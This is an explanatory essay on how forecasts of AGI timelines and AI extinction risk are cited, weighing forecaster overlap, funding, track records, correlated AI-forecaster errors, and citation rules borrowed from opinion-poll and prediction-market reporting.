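Forecasters have occasionally tried to avoid this sort of feedback. One planned to write Metaculus questions on how the effective altruism community would answer future surveys about its priorities. Others on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that people might adopt the priorities they were predicted to have, and the forecaster dropped the plan. A commenter on *broad timelines*, a post about uncertainty over AGI dates, gave probabilities close to their personal view "to avoid deference cascades", in which people adopt one another's views until nobody can tell where those views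 came from.

I don't know of a documented case in which an advocate's claim visibly moved a crowd forecast and the same advocate later cited that forecast as outside support.

Each step has happened, but people rarely record why they changed a forecast, so a loop could be common and leave no evidence.

### Who pays for the forecasts

Funders can influence forecasting without changing anyone's answers. The XPT's funders worried that questions about catastrophes from engineered and natural pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left them out of the main tournament and asked them in a survey afterwards, according to Hadshar. Participants spent months debating AI but gave their pathogen estimates only once, which makes the two sets of estimates harder to compare.

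Open Philanthropy paid for the later adversarial collaboration and was also among the largest funders of work on AI risk. It employed people whose forecasts others cite, including Cotra and Karnofsky. A critic can reasonably want to know this before treating the study as outside evidence.

The results give little support to the idea that funders bought agreement. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the sceptics' 0.12% in the later study are among the most useful figures for people who think the risk is small, and the Forecasting Research Institute published both prominently. Funding probably has more effect on which subjects get a tournament. A reader who sees many forecasts of extinction from AI and few of, say, the harm from delaying new medicines may conclude that forecasters consider extinction from AI more important.

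### Why overlap doesn't make a forecast wrong

Because many forecasters worry about AI, their agreement with other worried people is weaker evidence than it looks. Their worry doesn't show that their forecasts are too high; seismologists who campaign for stricter building codes can still be right about earthquakes. Someone who had never heard an AI risk advocate speak could still learn a lot from the Metaculus forecast, because it would be their first report of the risk.

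#### Track records

A group with a good record deserves some trust whoever its members are. The XPT experts had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts of AI benchmarks were more accurate. AI experts also did better than superforecasters in Todd's scoring. If the experts' early dates had come only from wishful or fearful thinking in a closed community, they should have done worse.

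Metaculus's record on AI is less clear. In an older tally of forecasts made a year before each question resolved, the ordinary crowd forecast had an average Brier score of 0.145 across 334 questions on all subjects. On the 13 questions about AI, it scored 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.107 on the same 13. Thirteen questions are too few to show much, but anyone who defends the AGI forecast by citing the site's general record should at least know that its AI record was once much worse.

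Nardo, a member of the AI safety community, limits the claim further in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026). Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Kokotajlo published in 2021, and found that the technical predictions had mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly hadn't. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI assistants in wide use by 2026. Whether AI causes a catastrophe will depend partly on what governments and companies do, which the community has predicted less well by Nardo's account.

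Averaging also improved accuracy in the XPT, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast on resolved questions was better than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. If every participant had made the same mistakes, the median forecast would have been no better than a typical participant's, so the participants didn't simply copy one another, at least on short-term questions.

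#### Interest and knowledge

People interested in AI risk may give higher estimates because they know more about it. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments.

The same active Metaculus user who doubted the site's extinction forecasts guessed that its forecasters had read more about existential risk than most people, but less than a typical organiser of a local effective altruism group. If so, they know enough to forecast better than a random sample of the public, but advocates wrote much of what they have read. Their forecasts would then partly measure how convincing that literature is to people who like forecasting.

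One superforecaster in the XPT recalled trying to persuade others that AI progress was more than hype. The main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect, and who became less sure of this after reading the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. By this one person's account, an interested forecaster supplied knowledge that a less interested one lacked.

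#### Sceptical panels are selected too

The superforecasters whom critics prefer also form a community. Hadshar describes them as a relatively small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. In the XPT, they were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting experts' answers. One would expect this from people who know how others in their group think.

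Choosing the XPT's superforecasters for their success in political forecasting was sensible, but it may favour people who expect the world to change slowly, since on most political questions it does. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 88 superforecasters provide about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and 1,800 people on Metaculus provide almost the same. Several participants also doubted how strictly the organisers had chosen the superforecasters, and one said he had been counted as a superforecaster but wasn't one.

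A critic who cites the XPT superforecasters and then another superforecaster panel may be double-counting, just as an advocate who cites Metaculus and Samotsvety may be. Agreement between groups with different backgrounds is more informative. On the LEAP panel, the experts' and superforecasters' median dates for AGI were three years apart, compared with 14 years for the equivalent groups in the XPT. The panelists worked from the same definition and follow the same news, but the two groups had a history of disagreeing, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between old colleagues would be.

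### Whether AI forecasters offer an outside view

An AI system has no social ties to effective altruism, so it might seem to be a good source of outside confirmation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. In a few minutes, anyone can ask several of these systems about AI risk and quote the answers as separate opinions.

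Competing AI forecasters may not be very independent of each other. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI superforecaster is usually an existing model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through research. Two companies can therefore sell competing forecasters built on the same model.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and calculated each model's error as its probability minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. On average, each model overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

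The correlation is hard to interpret because some shared error is due to chance. Two unbiased forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have identical errors under this measure, and so a correlation of 1. But these models' Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions, so better forecasters could have avoided much of the error. Some of the questions had probably resolved before the models finished training, but leaving out the most likely cases hardly changed the correlation.

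These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and today's specialised forecasters are much more accurate, but they aren't necessarily more independent. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. An AI forecaster that agrees with superforecasters about AI may have learned the same caution from the same texts.

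AI forecasters are also particularly weak on conditional questions, which matter most here because many forecasts of AI risk are conditional, such as the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

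People may in turn copy the AI systems, which would make human crowds less independent. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the end of October and the following February, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the probabilities that the three models gave, but the later forecasts and the models' probabilities were also both closer to the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd had closed only about 2% of its gap with the models, and the data were consistent with anything from a 3% move away from the models to a 7% move towards them.

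This is weak evidence that copying doesn't happen. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. It also compared the crowd with models that didn't exist in February 2023, when few forecasters could have been using ChatGPT seriously. Spiro suggests the influence ran mostly the other way, with the models picking up human biases from their training data. Before ChatGPT, people's forecasts were too high or too low on much the same subjects as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five categories of question.

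If the models did learn their biases from people, their training text presumably also included the Metaculus medians, the XPT results and many arguments about AI risk. An AI system that puts the risk of extinction at 5% could be weighing the evidence or repeating a popular number. Researchers could test this by removing published forecasts from the text a system is given and checking whether its answer changes.

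## Proposed rules for fair citation

Nobody seems to have published a full set of rules for quoting AI forecasts. Most existing proposals are single requests from readers who caught a particular mistake. Pollsters have much more detailed rules for opinion polls, and several would suit forecasts with small changes.

### What readers and critics have asked for

The main text should explain who the forecasters are, as requested by the reader who complained that AISafety.info had listed Metaculus under "experts". This is the easiest rule to follow, since "a site open to anyone" is only five words, though it carries less authority than "experts". A selected group such as Samotsvety needs a longer description that covers both its members' excellent records and their unusual interest in AI.

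The reader who challenged the 2042 date in the climate report wanted the report to describe what the Metaculus question measures, because "AGI" suggests more than the criteria require. Such a description usually takes about a dozen words, but an honest one can make the forecast useless to the writer. The 96% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" sounds like strong support for an argument about mass unemployment until the writer has to call it a forecast of how AI will do in graduate exams. Writers will therefore be most tempted to omit the description when it would most change how readers interpret the forecast.

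A commenter on the AISafety.info article thought that anyone who cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers should mention the 69-year gap between its dates for automating all tasks and all occupations. This takes only a clause and stops both sides from picking the date they prefer. Applying the same rule to every survey would be too strict. The XPT had 172 questions, and some answers will conflict in any survey of that size. Someone who quotes researchers on extinction doesn't need to explain what those researchers think about jobs. A more workable rule would cover only conflicting answers that could change the reader's conclusion. It would still require anyone who quotes the XPT superforecasters' median of 2060 for AGI to include their 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

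In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind their forecasts. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only combine researchers' numbers. Someone quoting a forecast could follow the same principle by giving the forecasters' main reason along with the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for its transparency, even though they consider most of its participants' reasoning about AI speculative. Publishing the reasons lets readers judge how well supported a forecast is, though it doesn't make the forecast more reliable.

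Many crowd forecasts have no shared reasoning to quote. About 1,900 people produced the Metaculus date for general AI, and they may have had very different reasons. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, has pointed out that prediction markets discourage traders from sharing their reasons, presumably because a trader who gives away a good argument can no longer profit from it. If writers applied the rule strictly, they could quote the XPT but hardly ever Metaculus or Kalshi. They could instead cite such forecasts and tell readers that the number comes without an explanation.

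The 80,000 Hours review of forecasts isn't written as guidance for other writers, but it is a good model for showing several groups side by side. Its table lists a date, strengths and weaknesses for each of five groups. For the leaders of AI companies, for example, it lists the best view of coming systems as a strength and the incentive to hype as a weakness. A writer who shows all the groups this way can't quietly use only the one that agrees with them. The main drawback is that the table has to be kept up to date, and 80,000 Hours itself left an old Metaculus date in the table when it updated the text.

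Rosenberg considers it especially important to compare the AI safety community's forecasts with those of more typical experts, so that people can judge how much to trust each group. He was defending the funding of forecasting research, including his own institute's, rather than proposing a rule for writers. A citation rule based on his point might call for quoting Samotsvety alongside LEAP's experts. Forecasts from two groups are easier to keep up to date than forecasts from five, and readers learn more if the two groups have different backgrounds. Deciding who counts as typical is hard. The XPT's experts would be a poor choice, because many of them had ties to effective altruism.

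### Rules from opinion polling

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members who publish a survey to disclose who paid for it, the exact wording, how they recruited participants, the dates, the number of responses and the limitations. They must also make a reasonable effort to put this information where readers can find it without following several links. The AISafety.info reader who objected to a footnote wanted something close to this. Members who cite other people's research must describe its methods and comparability accurately.

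AAPOR's rules are for researchers, whereas the European Survey Research Association (ESRA) has a guide for journalists, who are in much the same position as someone quoting Metaculus. *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026) advises them to publish results only with the dates and exact wording, to include margins of error and to declare conflicts of interest. It also advises them to compare surprising results with other studies and report any disagreement. ESRA worries that journalists cover striking polls while more moderate and accurate ones stay "in the file drawer". The same could easily happen with AI forecasts, since a forecast of AGI in 2027 is more newsworthy than one of AGI in 2047.

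Some polling rules don't fit forecasts. Pollsters want to know what a whole population thinks, so ESRA is extremely sceptical of polls that rely on volunteers. A crowd forecast only has to be accurate, and the volunteers on Metaculus have a good record on ordinary questions even though they aren't a representative sample. ESRA's warning about size does apply to forecasts, because recruiting more volunteers doesn't correct a bias in who volunteers. A writer who is short of space can therefore leave out the number of forecasters, since a phrase like "nearly 2,000 people" will probably impress readers more than it should.

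A writer should give the range around a forecast but not call it a margin of error. A poll's margin of error shows how far a random sample is likely to be from the whole population, and AAPOR doesn't let members give a measure of precision for a survey of volunteers unless they explain the model behind it. The range on Metaculus describes the forecasters' uncertainty about AI and doesn't allow for the possibility that the whole crowd is biased.

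AAPOR members must also disclose anything participants saw beforehand that could have influenced their answers. For the XPT, that would include the list of earlier estimates of AI risk. Only a tournament's organisers can collect forecasts before participants see such a list, but a writer can mention in about ten words that participants had access to it. Nobody seems to have asked writers who quote AI forecasts to do this. It would take some research, since writers seldom know what the forecasters had read.

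AAPOR doesn't allow members to describe AI-generated answers as a poll. By the same reasoning, someone who averages the answers of several chatbots shouldn't call the result a crowd forecast.

#### Prediction markets

Most advice on quoting market prices comes from journalism. Since November 2025, companies such as Polymarket and Kalshi have made deals with CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones, Yahoo Finance and others to show betting odds in news coverage, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (2026). A proposal in The Intercept (2026) would require outlets to disclose the terms of these deals and forbid reporters to cite markets as valid forecasts. Tofel, in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*, would bar journalists from betting on subjects they cover.

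Disclosing a deal does an outlet little harm beyond embarrassment, but a ban on citing markets would deprive readers of some useful information. Vincent's *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* reports that an academic market run by the University of Iowa beat the polls 74% of the time in elections from 1988 to 2004. That market limited each trader to $500, and its record on elections is weak evidence about AGI.

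Vincent recommends describing the odds as bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. He cites research from London Business School and Yale in which 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement in prices towards the right level, so it is misleading to introduce a price with "thousands of traders think". In *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, the blogger whirligigbear wants journalists to report how much money has changed hands and how easy it is to trade, and to avoid contracts with too little trading. A writer who follows this advice will not quote a price for an AI contract that has only a few traders.

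### Rules that nobody seems to have proposed

Writers could name a source in advance and keep quoting it. This rule is inferred from the way some people have stopped quoting forecasts that moved against them. The closest polling equivalent is ESRA's preference for regular surveys that keep largely the same questions. Under this rule, ARK Invest would have had to print its Metaculus chart again in January 2026.

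The rule removes bias but doesn't make the forecast precise. Take again five independent forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of five years. The earliest is 5.8 years too early on average, and its error varies around that with a standard deviation of 3.3 years. The root-mean-square error, a common measure of typical error, is

√(5.8² + 3.3²) ≈ 6.7 years

Someone who commits to one of the five forecasts at random has no bias but still has a typical error of five years. Committing to the average would be even more accurate, but this makes sense only if all five are for the same event.

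A writer can also evade the rule by committing to a source that already favors their view. Sources go out of date too. The weak AGI question may now depend mostly on one video game, and a writer should be free to stop citing it. A sensible exception would let writers switch sources if they explain why and quote the old and new sources together once.

The rule that writers should disclose ties to the forecasters is another inference, drawn from AAPOR's rule about sponsors and ESRA's about conflicts of interest. Someone who paid for a forecast, took part in it or helps run the site should tell readers. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could mention that its co-founder also co-founded Metaculus. The disclosure takes about ten words, but it makes the writer somewhat less credible to readers who treat any connection as proof of bias. The rule should probably not extend to friendships,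 because the field is so small that most writers would have something to declare and readers would soon ignore the declarations.

### Whether disclosure rules changed poll reporting

Journalists have had recommended lists of polling details to report for decades, so their record gives some idea of what to expect from similar rules for forecasts. *Reporting the polls* (Louwerse and van Dijk, 2021) combines 13 earlier studies from ten countries. The table shows how often news reports gave each detail, averaged over the studies that checked for it.

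| Detail | Share of news reports |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the poll | 79% |
| Who commissioned it | 67% |
| Dates | 50% |
| Sample size | 43% |
| Population | 42% |
| Wording of the question | 32% |
| Margin of error | 25% |

Journalists usually named the pollster but left out the question about two-thirds of the time. If people quote AI forecasts in the same way, they will name Metaculus and leave out the four tests. Some journalists don't name a poll at all. *According to the Polls…*, a study of American network news before the 2020 election, found that half of the references to election polls were only to "the polls" in general, which is like writing "forecasters expect" about AI.

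The *Canada Elections Act* (2000) requires the first person to publish an election poll, and anyone who repeats it within 24 hours, to name the sponsor and the pollster and give details such as the dates. In *Regulatory Compliance in Opinion Poll Reporting During the 2004 Canadian Election*, Ferguson and De Clercy (2005) examined 18 newspapers and found low compliance, but they still thought the law was worth keeping and wanted the authorities to enforce it.

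*The Regulation of Poll Reporting in Canada* (Gosselin and Pétry, 2009) compared election polls in three newspapers with other polls, which Canada's poll-reporting law didn't cover. The other polls came with at least as much technical information. The comparison could have missed a small effect of the law, because long articles about a newspaper's own polls gave more detail than passing mentions of other people's, and the mix of articles may have differed between the two groups. It would probably have shown a large effect. A 24-hour limit would also make such a law almost useless for AI forecasts, which people quote for months or years.

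*Mediernes formidling af meningsmålinger*, a study of 424 articles from four large Danish newspapers, found that journalists gave only about half of seven recommended details about polls, but that their reporting improved between 2005 and 2011. In the Netherlands, the share of articles about polls that mentioned a margin of error rose from 6% in 2010 to 65% in 2017.

Louwerse and van Dijk attribute part of the Dutch improvement to how the results were presented to journalists. A news report had a 74% chance of mentioning the uncertainty if the headline result was a range, such as 15 to 19 seats, compared with 7% if the result had an ordinary margin of error and 6% if it had none. The ranges came mainly from a single site that combined several polls, so something else about that site may have contributed. Journalists who were given ranges still reported meaningless changes, often describing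 a move from 19–23 seats to 20–24 as a gain of one seat.

The Dutch results suggest that writers copy whatever the source displays most prominently. Prediction markets publish a single probability, as CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) points out, so writers have no range to copy. Metaculus does publish a range, but writers still have to decide to include it.

### A sentence rewritten

Suppose somebody wrote this in June 2026:

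> Metaculus predicts AGI by 2033.

A version that gives the date of the forecast, the forecasters, the event and the range could be:

> In June 2026, users of Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, gave a 50% chance that one AI system would pass four tests, including assembling a model car, by 2033 (25% by 2029, 75% by 2041).

The sentence has grown from five words to 37. Its readers now know that the forecasters needn't be experts and that the "AGI" has to assemble a model car. They also know that the crowd saw a one in four chance that AGI wouldn't arrive until after 2041, which the original sentence left out. Anyone who read it in October could have noticed that the forecast was several months old and looked up the new median, which was in 2030.

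To compare groups as well, the writer could add:

> A panel of AI experts surveyed that spring gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives before 2100.

The comparison almost doubles the length, to 68 words, because the second forecast needs its own definition and condition. The two dates are for different events, so they don't show how much the groups disagree, but readers can see that 2033 isn't the only date available. The passage still doesn't explain why either group chose its date.

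The writer could also have followed the same rules while quoting the weak AGI question, whose median was June 2028. The 37-word sentence would then mention a 1984 Atari game instead of a model car. Disclosure wouldn't have prevented the writer from choosing the earlier date, but a reader who saw that the test included the game could decide how much weight to give the date.

### Objections to the rules

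#### Readers may ignore long caveats

Louwerse and van Dijk describe a 2010 study by Wichmann, who varied the number of methodological details in newspaper articles about polls. Readers absorbed and remembered the information better with four details than with one, but found it harder with eight. The 37-word sentence has four details, which may be about right. The comparison with the expert panel probably belongs in a separate sentence or a table. Wichmann's result is only a rough guide, because the study was about polls, and readers can remember a caveat without changing their conclusion.

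Some readers will misunderstand even a well-described probability. Nathaniel Rakich, a former editor at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, told CJR that people see a 70% chance and round it up to 100%. His former colleague G. Elliott Morris has called for more stories to give the margin of error near the top. For AI forecasts, that would mean putting the range beside the date, even if the explanation of the tests comes in the next paragraph.

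#### Tables can make weak sources look equal to strong ones

The table from 80,000 Hours lists an "unclear definition" of AGI for the leaders of AI companies, but gives them as much space as a survey of thousands of researchers. It lists incentives to hype and a lack of forecasting expertise as weaknesses without showing which is more serious. A hurried reader may just count how many groups give an early date.

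It is better for writers to include every group and show how much they trust each one. Leaving out the weaker groups would bring back selective citation, because the writer would decide which ones are weak. 80,000 Hours says only that it puts some weight on all the groups. Epoch AI published a numerical weight for each source when it combined forecasts in 2023, so a reader who distrusted Samotsvety could reduce its weight and recalculate the result. The drawback is that writers have to defend weights that are partly guesses.

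#### Nobody enforces the rules

Polling has little formal enforcement either. Vincent notes that AAPOR's code is voluntary, although AAPOR can investigate complaints about its members. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* recognises organisations that pledge to disclose their methods, but AAPOR doesn't judge the quality of those methods. Pollsters still had a reason to join because, according to HuffPost, the statistician Nate Silver counted support for the initiative as a sign of good methods in his pollster ratings. Nobody seems to publish a similar rating of people who quote AI forecasts.

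Forecasters can do some of the enforcement themselves. AAPOR members must correct factual misrepresentations of their data, and must correct public ones in as similar a forum as possible. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus could adopt the same rule, since they know what their questions mean. Corrections would take staff time and wouldn't always work. The AI Futures Project publicly corrected newspapers in January 2026, but Voss repeated the mistake later that year.

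Editors probably have more power than forecasters, because they can apply a rule to their own writers before publication. The Associated Press tells its journalists that a poll isn't news merely because it exists. It also says poll results that preview an election must never be the headline or lead of a story, according to the American Press Institute. A newspaper or campaign group could treat forecast dates for AGI the same way, though it would lose some attention-grabbing headlines.

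Morris would go further. He told CJR that "absolutely no one has to be reporting" the betting markets' odds. Many who write about AI, including PauseAI, could also make their case without citing a number.
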